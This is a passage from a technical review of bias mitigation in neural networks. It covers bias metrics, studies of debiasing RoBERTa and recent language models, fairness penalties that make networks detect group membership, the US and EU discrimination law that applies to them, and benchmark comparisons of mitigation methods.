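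Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, examined the most common intrinsic measure of bias, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It compares, for example, how much closer male words are to career words than to family words with the same difference for female words. They made word embeddings more or less biased, then trained hundreds of networks, each on one version, for coreference in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish.

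In coreference, WEAT was moderately correlated with application bias for word2vec embeddings, but not for those from fastText, which builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word. In English hate speech detection, WEAT correlated positively with the gap in recall when the researchers changed the finished vectors, but negatively when they changed the text used to train them. In Spanish, they found a positive correlation only in a narrow subset of the results, and they thought it was probably noise.

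One explanation is that WEAT and the applications tested different associations. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with words taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high in coreference but remained weak or absent in hate speech detection. Even embeddings with a WEAT score of zero left a performance gap of about 0.1 in coreference. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) removed the match between datasets in Orgad and colleagues' test by measuring intrinsic bias on a different dataset from application bias, and the correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025). *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five language models on the biographies and found strong correlations for some intrinsic measures and weaker ones for others.

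An intrinsic measure of bias in a representation best predicts bias in an application when researchers design the measure around that application. Developers who release a general-purpose network do not know all its future applications, so they cannot rely on having a measure that fits each one.

### Changing the pretrained network

Correlations also do not show whether bias in a pretrained network causes bias in the application. *The Birth of Bias* (2022), a case study of an older type of language network, found that it can. It reports that changing gender bias in the network's input embeddings changed the network's bias in a later task.

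Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found much less effect in RoBERTa. They removed bias directions from its embeddings, added random noise, or replaced all its pretrained weights with random ones. They then fine-tuned the whole network to predict professions or detect toxic comments. Even when they subtracted the bias directions with 50 times the usual strength, the gender gaps across professions had a correlation of 0.96 with the original gaps. A uniform reduction in the gaps would also give a high correlation, but individual results suggest that this didn't happen. The network was still 1.3 times more likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography used "he" rather than "she".

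The fine-tuning data explained far more of the bias. In a regression, a 10 percent increase in the share of women in a profession was associated with a 6.5 percent increase in women's true positive rate relative to men's. A reduction in pretrained bias as large as the mitigation achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent. But balancing the fine-tuning data did not help either, and the gaps afterwards had a 0.94 correlation with the original ones. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing the numbers of men and women does not change how the biographies describe them.

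Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that some improvements carry over to a second dataset. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a bias-reduction method, discarded the head, and fine-tuned the network on another dataset without any such method. The table compares this with fine-tuning only on the second dataset and with fine-tuning on both datasets without reducing bias.

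| First task → second task | Bias measure | Second dataset only | Both, no mitigation | Both, mitigation on first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (Stormfront → Gab) | Uneven false alarms across groups (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Hate speech (Gab → Stormfront) | Uneven false alarms across groups (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 |
| Toxicity (two Twitter datasets) | African American English tweets left unflagged, % (higher is better) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
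| Professions → coreference | Stereotype gap (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 |

In both hate speech tests, most of the improvement came from training on a second dataset, whether or not Jin and colleagues reduced bias on the first. Their method in those tests penalised the network for changing its predictions when they deleted a word such as "Muslim", which doesn't target representations. The toxicity and coreference tests are better evidence about cleaning representations because they used an adversary on the hidden layer. The benefit was about two points for toxicity. For coreference, mitigation only partly undid the harm of training on professions first.

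Freezing the cleaned encoder did not reliably preserve the benefit. In the toxicity test, it reduced the share of African American English tweets left unflagged from 81.2 to 64.8 percent and overall accuracy from 91.2 to 83.3 percent. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder gives the new head too little to work with, so the head relies on simple but misleading cues. In one of the two hate speech tests, however, freezing reduced bias from 12.2 to 7.8.

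The two studies are compatible. Steed and colleagues mostly edited or randomised the network before it had learned any task, so it could still learn the bias in the new data during fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues changed how the network handled one task and, in their most successful tests, then trained it on a similar task.

### Associations and decisions in recent language models

Recent language models can make decisions from written instructions, without a separately trained head. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest high social status. In one set of prompts, each model divided 100 probability points among schools or universities of different prestige, given only a surname. In another, it assessed applicants for university places, jobs,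 research fellowships and legal aid whose profiles were identical except for the name.

Gemini 3.6 Flash associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than common surnames, by 62 points, the largest difference of any model. Yet it assessed applicants with either kind of name practically the same. Five of the eight models met the study's standard for a negligible effect, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had the largest effect in favour of elite names, just under a tenth of a standard deviation, although its association was among the weakest at 7 points. Across the models, the correlation between association and effect on decisions was 0.20 (p = 0.63), which is too imprecise to rule out a substantial relationship.

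The study measured associations through prompts and did not probe hidden layers, so it does not show how much information about status the models' representations contain. Each profile also contained four kinds of relevant evidence about the applicant. A surname could matter more when the model has little other evidence.

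## Networks that become fair by detecting group membership, and what the law allows

Shen and colleagues found that a network can make fair decisions while its hidden layers still reveal each person's group. A penalty for demographic parity can even cause this, because the most accurate way to equalise selection rates is to treat the groups differently, which may be illegal in the United States.

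### The most accurate route to parity

Suppose a lender accepts everyone whose estimated probability of repaying is at least 0.5, and now wants to narrow the gap in selection rates between group A, which it accepts at a higher rate, and group B. Rejecting an applicant in A whose probability is 0.55 lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. Rejecting one whose probability is 0.90 lowers it by 0.80. The lender therefore loses the least accuracy by rejecting people in A who are just above 0.5 and accepting people in B who are just below it, which raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B.

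Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) prove in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that the most accurate classifier within a given parity gap always uses a separate probability threshold for each group. The reductions method does the same thing less visibly. In the loan example, where accepting someone from A added 0.3 to the penalty and accepting someone from B subtracted 0.3, the expected penalty is lowest when the classifier accepts people in A with a probability above 0.65 and people in B with a probability above 0.35.

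Using two thresholds requires knowing each applicant's group. A network that uses S only during training can still apply any group-specific rule if the other features determine S exactly and the network is powerful enough to compute S from them. Lipton and colleagues make this point against several research papers that assumed such a network cannot treat groups differently. They argue that a network that computes S from other features should be no less suspect in law than one that takes S as an input.

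If the features reveal S only partly, the outcome can be worse. Lipton and colleagues simulated a company that had hired purely on work experience, and women had less experience on average. They applied Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint to equalise hiring rates. The constrained classifier favoured long hair, which was irrelevant to the job but more common among women. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and accepted some long-haired men whom an unconstrained classifier would have rejected.

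The same pattern appeared in about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme, after a quarter of the women's admissions were changed to rejections to imitate past bias. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance. The constraint turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other features resembled the men's.

Group-specific thresholds avoid this because they never change the order of applicants within a group. They also gave more equal selection rates on most of the public datasets that Lipton and colleagues tested. The table shows the protected group's selection rate as a percentage of the other group's, with the thresholds set to match the constrained classifier's accuracy.

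| Prediction | Untreated | Constraint, S used only in training | Group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31 | 29 | 53 |
| Bank customer subscribes | 82 | 102 | 100 |
| Credit card default | 88 | 85 | 100 |
| Employee leaves | 65 | 69 | 100 |
| Customer leaves | 49 | 84 | 100 |

Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference comes from the constraint's approximations. They also warn that methods that hide S from the finished classifier give developers an incentive to add features that predict the group but not the outcome. Fazelpour and Lipton argue in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) that these methods risk amplifying the injustices they are meant to address, because they ignore what caused the disparity.

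### Stronger penalties, more recoverable groups

Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, tested whether neural networks learn to detect groups. They used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling", "young" and "male". They formed 72 pairs from nine of the labels, with one label in each pair as the task and the other as the protected attribute.

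For each pair, they trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with 12 different weights on the squared gap in mean scores. They then froze each network and trained a linear probe to predict the protected attribute from its last layer. They left out networks that the penalty had caused to give almost the same answer for everyone.

In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty went with a more accurate probe. The relationship was statistically significant in 62 pairs, and chance alone would produce about two. When the task was to predict whether someone had been labelled "attractive" and gender was the protected attribute, the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98 percent. Lohaus and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a smaller network, with a second set of photographs, and with "massaging", a method that changes the training labels of borderline cases before training.

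A *linear* probe does so well because the network's last layer is also linear. Its score is w · z + b, so it can lower every score in one group only if some direction in the representation separates the groups. A parity penalty pushes the encoder to create that direction. In plots of the last layer, men and women were mixed together in the network trained without the penalty and formed two largely separate clusters in the network trained with it.

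Gender is easy to see in a photograph, so these networks could come close to using exact group-specific thresholds. A network given only an applicant's income and employment history may have much weaker clues to group membership, as in the admissions data. The experiments also tested only demographic parity, so they do not show that penalties on error rates have the same effect.

### A network with two heads

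To find out how the penalised networks reached their decisions, Lohaus and colleagues built one that detects groups openly. It has one encoder and two heads. The first head, f, predicts the task label, and the second, g, predicts the protected attribute, with values close to 0 or 1. After training, the developer combines them into a single score,

F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂,

and accepts anyone for whom F is positive. The developer chooses a₁ and a₂ by searching for the most accurate combination within the permitted parity gap.

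Suppose g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and a lender wants thresholds of 0.65 and 0.35. As logits, these are 0.62 and −0.62, so a₁ = −1.24 and a₂ = 0.62. Consider an applicant with f = 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.57. If the network classifies them as a member of A, they score 0.30 − 1.24 + 0.62 = −0.32 and the lender rejects them. If it classifies them as a member of B, they score 0.30 + 0.62 = 0.92 and get the loan.

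Both heads are weighted sums of the same representation, so the developer can merge them into one head with weights w_f + a₁ × w_g. The merged network has the same architecture as an ordinary classifier, so nobody could tell from its layout that it contains a group detector.

The two-head network was also easier to control than the penalty. Lohaus and colleagues tested whether each method could cut the parity gap by 80 percent on eight tasks, with gender as the protected attribute. The two-head network and Lipton and colleagues' thresholds succeeded on all eight with similar accuracy, although only the thresholds needed each person's recorded gender. Massaging succeeded on four tasks and the penalty on one. Changing the two-head network's gap takes a new search over a₁ and a₂, whereas the penalty requires training a new network for each weight.

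For the "attractive" task, Lohaus and colleagues then used the two heads to imitate a penalised network, choosing a₁ and a₂ so that F matched its decisions as closely as possible. F disagreed with that network about as often as a second network did when trained with the same penalty from a different random start. Conversely, subtracting a multiple of g from the penalised network's score recovered an untreated network's decisions about as well as retraining an untreated network did.

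This let them test how decisions would change if a person appeared to belong to the other group. They replaced each person's g with the other group's median and left f unchanged. On the "attractive" task, this changed up to 30 percent of decisions for the fairest penalised networks and up to 35 percent for massaging. Retraining the network alone changed about 7 percent. On the smiling task, where the penalty had narrowed the gap only from 0.15 to 0.10, few decisions changed, and they could not tell whether the network was treating the groups differently.

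The test changes an input to the imitation, not to the penalised network. It can show that a network probably treats many people differently because of their apparent gender, but not that it treated a particular person differently for that reason, because retraining alone would have changed some of the same decisions.

### The argument that such networks break US law

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because they belong to a protected group. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a group at a substantial disadvantage without adequate justification. An employer that uses disparate treatment to avoid disparate impact can still break the law.

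The most relevant rule for classifiers is a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. It forbids employers to use different cutoff scores for different groups in "employment related tests", even as affirmative action. It also forbids them to adjust scores or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, sex or other protected characteristics. Separate cutoffs for each group are the most accurate and transparent way to reach parity, but they are also the method that employment law most clearly prohibits.

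Lohaus and colleagues argue that penalised networks fall under the same prohibition. An employer can commit disparate treatment by using an inferred attribute, as in *Hunt v. Cromartie*, where the plaintiffs showed that location had served as a proxy for race. Their two-head network does this by design, because it changes people's scores according to apparent race or gender. Courts also accept indirect evidence that "similarly situated" people were treated systematically differently. The same evidence applies to a penalised network if it makes nearly the same decisions as the two-head network.

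"Are Two Heads the Same as One? Identifying Disparate Treatment in Fair Neural Networks" concludes that networks that become fair by detecting group membership are likely to be unlawful in a wide range of US settings. The paper's analysis covers education, employment and housing, but it stresses that the finding applies only to some methods on some datasets. The problem is greatest when the untreated network has a large parity gap and the developer forces that gap close to zero.

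Legal scholars disagree about how broadly the argument applies. Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued in 2017 that building fairness into a system's design is safer than correcting scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this is true only if nobody knows how the trained system works, and that their method can reveal how it works. Deborah Hellman argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, so even using the protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be lawful.

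Jason Bent takes a stricter view than Lohaus and colleagues. He argues that combining racial data with any fairness constraint expresses an intention to treat races differently, even if the developer uses the data only in training. He would also count any decision that the constraint changes as evidence of different treatment. But retraining changes 7 percent of decisions, so there is no single "unconstrained" decision to compare with, which is a good reason to reject this second test.

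An employer might also deny that people with similar scores are similarly situated. If the training labels record biased past decisions, a man and a woman with the same score may not be equally qualified. Michael Selmi similarly argued that in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case about a promotion exam for firefighters, the city should have challenged the exam's predictive value. Lohaus and colleagues expect this defence to work only in very narrow circumstances. They are more optimistic about constraints on error rates, because the court in *Ricci* did not object to using race to check that a test worked equally well for everyone.

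### Does removing the attribute avoid the problem?

Lohaus and colleagues did not test representational methods. They do not expect the same result for them, because the last layer of a network trained with these methods should contain no information about the group. They leave open whether earlier layers detect group membership.

For linear erasure, the algebra makes the distinction look thin. LEACE replaces a representation z with z − δ × c(z), where δ is the difference between the group means and c(z) is a linear score for how strongly z indicates group A. The mean of c is exactly one point higher in A than in B. If a lender keeps its old linear head, f(z) = w · z + b, each applicant's new score is

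f(z) − (w · δ) × c(z).

This has the same form as the two-head score, with c in place of g. The multiplier, w · δ, is the gap between the groups' mean scores. LEACE therefore takes points from people who resemble the higher-scoring group, as the merged network does. Since c is a matter of degree, a member of B who resembles A also loses points, as the short-haired women did in the hiring example.

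A developer who chooses erasure can truthfully tell a court that the head has no linear access to group membership. But an opponent could argue that the edit adjusts scores according to inferred group membership. This argument is weaker if the developer trains a new head on the edited representations, because then there are no earlier scores for the edit to adjust.

### US federal policy since 2025

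Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Federal Register, 2025). In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money.

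Other agencies followed in 2026:

- **Lending.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a rule in April that ends its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).
- **Housing.** In January, the housing department proposed to remove all its disparate-impact rules under the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).
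- **Education.** The Education Department dropped the standard in July, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- **Health care.** The health department has issued a similar final rule, which KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes.

The most important document for employers is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 9, 2026 legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It calls the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines, which are behind the 80 percent rule, unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidance of this kind, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

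The Office of Legal Counsel states in the opinion that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter racial balance. This statement matters more for developers than the opinion's conclusion about the guidelines. The test depends on the developer's purpose rather than on the network's behaviour, which Lohaus and colleagues studied. On that reading, an adversary or a projection is no safer legally than a penalty if the developer uses it to equalise selection rates by race. A record showing that the developer chose λ to reach a target selection ratio could be evidence of that purpose. A developer who removes race to stop a network relying on it can cite a different purpose, but would need records that support it.

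The opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. The sources it cites for the sentence about race-neutral actions include a voting-rights case and a dissent. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court expressly left the constitutional question open. Zheliabovskii (2026), in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, points out that workers can still bring disparate-impact suits themselves. Asian Americans Advancing Justice – AAJC (2026), a civil rights group, argues that employers must therefore keep addressing practices that cause unjustified disparities.

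In such a suit, the worker first shows that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. A second network with the same accuracy and a smaller gap looks like such an alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel would require proof that the alternative is just as effective, including in cost, so a network that is two points less accurate would probably not qualify.

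An employer therefore risks private suits if it leaves a large unexplained gap, and a claim of disparate treatment, which the EEOC now prioritizes, if it closes the gap with a parity penalty. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reports in *The Death of Disparate Impact* that Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal denounced these priorities because of the growing use of hiring tools that may contain biases. It is safer to measure the gaps and fix any features that are unrelated to the job or badly measured before adding a constraint. If a constraint is still necessary, one on error rates is easier to defend than one on selection rates.

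### State law

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for protected groups, so a network that infers race from an address could violate the Act even if the aim is to help a disadvantaged group.

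California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to discrimination claims. An employer in either state has a reason to keep measuring disparities even though federal agencies have lost interest in them.

### European Union law

EU law calls disparate impact indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits apparently neutral practices that put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless those practices serve a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A lender whose classifier produced a large gap between racial or ethnic groups would have to justify using it, which would be difficult if a fairer classifier with similar accuracy were available.

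Lohaus and colleagues note that the EU allows more latitude than the US for correcting indirect discrimination. In *Kalanke* (1995), however, the Court of Justice ruled against a scheme in Bremen that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were underrepresented. Fixed thresholds that favour one group could meet the same objection.

EU law is now clearer on whether developers may collect the data they need to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act, and has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 4a lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, for this purpose. Previously, the Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. It now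 extends to providers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use either kind. Gender and age are not in the EU's special categories of data, so developers do not need this permission to use them.

The permission applies only where the processing is "strictly necessary", and the conditions affect the choice of method:

- **Other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective.** If a method that needs no attribute labels, such as H-SAL, works well enough, a developer may struggle to justify using labels for training. Checking the result would still require some.
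- **Nobody else may receive or access the sensitive data.** A credit bureau can train an encoder itself and release the representations, but it cannot rely on Article 4a to send a bank its customers' ethnicity.
- **The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.** This suits penalties, fitted encoders and projections, which use S only during training. Group-specific thresholds need S for every new applicant, so they fit the condition badly.

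Using an inferred attribute may not avoid these rules. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that data which indirectly reveal sensitive information can count as sensitive data. Using a head that predicts each applicant's ethnicity could therefore require a legal basis for every decision. The same reasoning could apply to a debiased representation if a probe can still recover ethnicity from it, so anyone planning to share representations has a legal reason to test for leakage first.

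The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring tools, do not apply until December 2, 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Article 4a already applies, so that developers can find and correct bias before then.

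## Comparisons of the approaches under the same conditions

Where the law allows either approach, a developer will want the one that loses less accuracy for the same gain in fairness. Most papers cannot show which approach does, because each tests its own method on its own version of the data. Han and colleagues compared the accuracies that several papers had reported for the same US census dataset and found differences of up to 17 percentage points. Few fairness methods reduce accuracy by nearly that much, so differences in data preparation could easily hide a method's effect or be mistaken for it.

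### What has to be equal

A fair comparison uses the same data, training and test split, and network for every method, and tunes each method equally well. Equal tuning is difficult because a gap penalty has one main setting, its weight λ, while an adversary also has a size, a learning rate and a training schedule. Cerrato and colleagues' tuning, for example, may have put adversarial training at a disadvantage.

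Comparing methods at a single setting can also mislead. Suppose a penalty on decisions gives an accuracy of 82 percent and a gap of 0.10, while an adversary gives 80 percent and 0.05. Neither method is better on both measures. But if a larger λ reduces the penalty's gap to 0.05 at an accuracy of 81 percent, the penalty is the better choice at that gap. Researchers therefore need to train each method at many settings and compare the curves of accuracy against fairness. They also need several random starts for each setting, since a difference smaller than the spread between runs may be due to chance.

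### The baseline that needs no new training

Both approaches have to outperform a much simpler one, which is to train the most accurate model possible and adjust its decisions afterwards. Hardt and colleagues proposed this for equalized odds in 2016. The developer chooses a separate threshold for each group and, where thresholds alone are not enough, randomizes some decisions.

Suppose that, with the best thresholds, a lender accepts 10 percent of unqualified applicants in each group, 80 percent of qualified applicants in group A and 70 percent of qualified applicants in group B. The lender can equalise the true positive rates by picking one in seven applicants from A at random and deciding their applications by a lottery that accepts 10 percent. The true positive rate in A falls to 6/7 × 0.80 + 1/7 × 0.10 = 0.70, and the false positive rate stays at 0.10. This is levelling down, and some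 qualified applicants in A lose a loan by chance.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether later methods had improved on post-processing. They trained more than 11,000 models for 11 prediction tasks on six datasets. In every case, post-processing the most accurate model could achieve any Pareto-optimal trade-off, meaning one where no other model had a smaller gap in error rates between groups without being less accurate.

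Two mistakes in earlier papers made other methods look better relative to post-processing. Some papers compared a fairness method built on a strong model with post-processing applied to a weaker one. Others let their own method leave a small fairness gap but required post-processing to close it completely. Cruz and Hardt correct for both by "unprocessing" each fairness-trained model, which means choosing new group thresholds that maximise its accuracy and ignore fairness. This shows how accurate the underlying model is, so they can compare it with others on equal terms.

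Lipton and colleagues proved that group-specific thresholds are the most accurate way to achieve demographic parity, which suggests why post-processing is so hard to outperform. If a model already estimates each person's probability of the outcome well, adding a fairness penalty can improve little.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reports a similar result for census data. It compares PF-SMG, an algorithm that trains a logistic regression to reduce prediction loss and disparity together, with decision rules applied to the scores of an ordinary logistic regression. The decision rules gave clearly better trade-offs. The paper attributes this gap to limitations of PF-SMG rather than to the rules' explicit use of the protected attribute. The comparison covers one dataset and one competing algorithm, and neither model is a neural network.

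Post-processing normally requires each applicant's group at the time of the decision, and US employment law prohibits separate cutoffs for different groups. It also leaves the representation unchanged, so it does not help a credit bureau hide group membership from a bank. A method that is less accurate than post-processing can still be worth using for either of these reasons.

### Images with an artificial colour bias

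Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared several methods on a dataset whose bias they controlled. They took 50,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object and converted some to grayscale, so that 95 percent of the training images were in colour for five of the classes and in grayscale for the other five. They then tested each network on a set of colour images and on a grayscale copy of that set. Colour does not predict the class in these test sets, so a network that relies on it loses accuracy.

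Ordinary training gave 89.0 percent accuracy on the colour images, while a network trained only on grayscale images reached 93.0 percent on them. The harm from the misleading correlation therefore outweighed the benefit of the extra colour information.

The table shows the average accuracy on the two test sets over five training runs.

| Method | Acts on | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 88.5 |
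| Showing rare combinations more often | Decision, through the loss | 89.1 |
| Adversary that should end up undecided | Hidden layer | 83.8 |
| Adversary with reversed gradient | Final layer | 84.1 |
| Predicting class and colour together, then correcting | Decision | 90.3 |
| Separate heads for colour and grayscale, scores added | Decision | 92.0 |

Both adversaries lowered accuracy by more than four points and made the predictions slightly more biased. Among the images that the ordinary network assigned to a given class, the split between colour and grayscale averaged 57 to 43. With the adversaries it was about 60 to 40, and with separate heads it was almost even.

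Adversarial training removed some information about colour. A linear probe's accuracy at distinguishing colour from grayscale images fell from 99.0 to 78.2 percent. But the same features seem to help with recognising objects. When Wang and colleagues trained a network only on colour images, so there was no skew to learn, a probe could still use its features to distinguish colour from grayscale with 82 percent accuracy. Training an encoder to hide the difference may therefore also remove features that are useful for recognising objects.

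Applying an adversary to the final layer instead of a hidden layer made little difference, and other combinations of layers and losses gave similar results. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adversaries than against removing bias from representations in general. The adversarial networks also used a different optimiser and trained for 500 passes through the data instead of 200, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled.

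The two best methods let the network use colour during training and corrected for it afterwards. One of them predicted object and colour together. Suppose ships appear mostly in colour and cats mostly in grayscale, so that colour ships make up 9.5 percent of the training data and colour cats 0.5 percent. The network gives a colour photograph a probability of 0.76 of being a colour ship and 0.19 of being a colour cat. Dividing each probability by the corresponding share gives 0.76/0.095 = 8 for the ship and 0.19/0.005 = 38 for the cat, so the corrected answer is "cat". Without this correction, the method's accuracy was 87.3 percent, lower than with ordinary training.

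The other design has one shared encoder and two heads. Each training image updates only the head for its own type, colour or grayscale. At test time, the network adds the two heads' scores for each class, so the image's type doesn't have to be specified. This probably works because the colour head favours the classes that were most common in its training images and the grayscale head favours the others, so the two preferences largely cancel. Using only the head that matched the image gave 88.9 percent accuracy.

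Wang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing colour with gender has limits. Colour and grayscale are distinct categories, whereas gender is more fluid. A network can also tell colour from grayscale much more easily than it can recognise gender, and converting an image to grayscale is a simple linear operation. Accuracy and fairness do not conflict in this test, because a network that ignores the correlation does better on both.

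They therefore repeated the comparison on the CelebA photographs, predicting 34 attributes such as smiling. On average, 80 percent of the people with a given attribute were of the same gender. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, giving equal weight to men and women with each attribute. The bias measure is positive if the predictions exaggerate the gender imbalance in the data and negative if they reduce it.

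| Method | Acts on | Precision (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversary | Hidden layer | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Separate heads, scores added | Decision | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Showing rare combinations more often | Decision, through the loss | 77.6 | −0.061 |

The adversary again came last, even after an extensive search over its settings. But the simplest method, which had helped only a little on the artificial data, now came first. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset and milder skew, which make a network less likely to memorise the few examples repeated during training. Separate heads helped most with attributes that were very unevenly distributed between men and women. Unlike those of the first experiment, these results are not averaged over several training runs. Neither experiment included a penalty on the gap between groups.

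### Hidden-layer methods under increasing bias

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics* (2021), Reddy, Sharma and colleagues trained about 3,000 models and studied only methods that act on a hidden layer. One dataset used handwritten digits, where even digits represented eligible people and the background color, blue or red, represented the protected attribute. The other was census data, with age as the protected attribute.

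They tested seven variants of three methods:

- **LAFTR**, Madras and colleagues' adversarial method.
- **CFair**, which trains against a separate adversary for each label.
- **FFVAE**, which divides the representation into a part that captures the protected attribute and a part that should not, and discards the first part.

All the approaches became less fair as the training data became more biased. A correlation between the sensitive attribute and eligibility reduced fairness more than a shortage of examples from one group. In the most extreme shortage, the data contained 25 digits with a blue background for every 24,975 with a red one. Making the whole dataset up to 1,000 times larger, with the same imbalance, helped one version of LAFTR but did little for an ordinary network.

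The treated networks often made fairer decisions than untreated ones. But when Reddy and colleagues froze the networks and trained new classifiers on their hidden layers, the classifiers could still detect the protected attribute, in many cases more accurately than in the untreated networks. The exception was the census data, where age was only one of 112 features and was fairly easy to remove.

Reddy and colleagues suspect that the decisions became fairer mainly because the methods' loss functions balance the groups, not because they remove the attribute. If so, a method designed to remove bias from representations can succeed because of how it changes the training objective. That would fit Shen and colleagues' finding that leakage poorly predicts which network makes fairer decisions.

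The study cannot show how much the methods reduce accuracy. For each measure, it reports the best test result over all settings, averaged over three random starts, so a method's accuracy and its fairness may come from different settings. This makes every method look better than it is. The study also doesn't include a method that acts directly on decisions.

### Five ways to make predictions independent of group

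The Fair Fairness Benchmark by Han and colleagues includes both approaches and covers 14 datasets. It uses the same data preparation, networks and learning-rate schedule for every method.

| Method | Acts on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the gap in mean scores | Decision | Larger weights usually give smaller gaps |
| Prejudice remover | Decision | Larger weights usually give smaller gaps |
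| Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) | Decision | Best overall trade-off, weaker on images |
| Adversary that receives the predictions | Decision | Scattered results, hard to control |
| LAFTR | Hidden layer | Steadiest fairness during training |

HSIC, which penalises any statistical dependence between scores and group membership, did best on tabular data, where it narrowed gaps with little loss of accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for constraining decisions. However, the method that was hardest to control, an adversarial one, also acts on decisions. Its results did not form a clear curve, so a developer could not rely on a larger weight to produce a smaller gap. Adversarial training can evidently be unstable even when it is not used to remove bias from the representation. LAFTR applies its adversary to the hidden layer, and its fairness fluctuated least during training.

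The benchmark tested 15 weights for HSIC and 14 for the adversary on predictions, the two leading methods, but only ten for LAFTR, which was the only method that acted on a hidden layer. The common schedule also kept adversaries from benefiting from a learning rate of their own. The benchmark leaves out the random and quantized encoders that hid the protected attribute best in Cerrato and colleagues' tests.

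HSIC can be used in either approach. Obliviator and an autoencoder by Simai and colleagues use it to erase information from representations, so its success in the benchmark does not show that it works best when applied to decisions. Testing that would require an experiment that applies the same penalty to decisions and to representations.

### The same penalty in two places

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, include a small experiment of this kind. Their method, DFL, trains an encoder and a head on top of a frozen pretrained network and penalises the distance covariance between the representation and the protected attribute. For two groups, the penalty is proportional to

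2 × average distance between the groups − average distance within A − average distance within B.

Suppose the representation is a single number: 0.9 for half of group A, 0.1 for the other half, and 0.5 for everyone in group B. Both groups average 0.5, but the expression equals 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so the penalty detects the difference. The penalty is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. DFL computes the penalty separately for each label because it aims at equalized odds.

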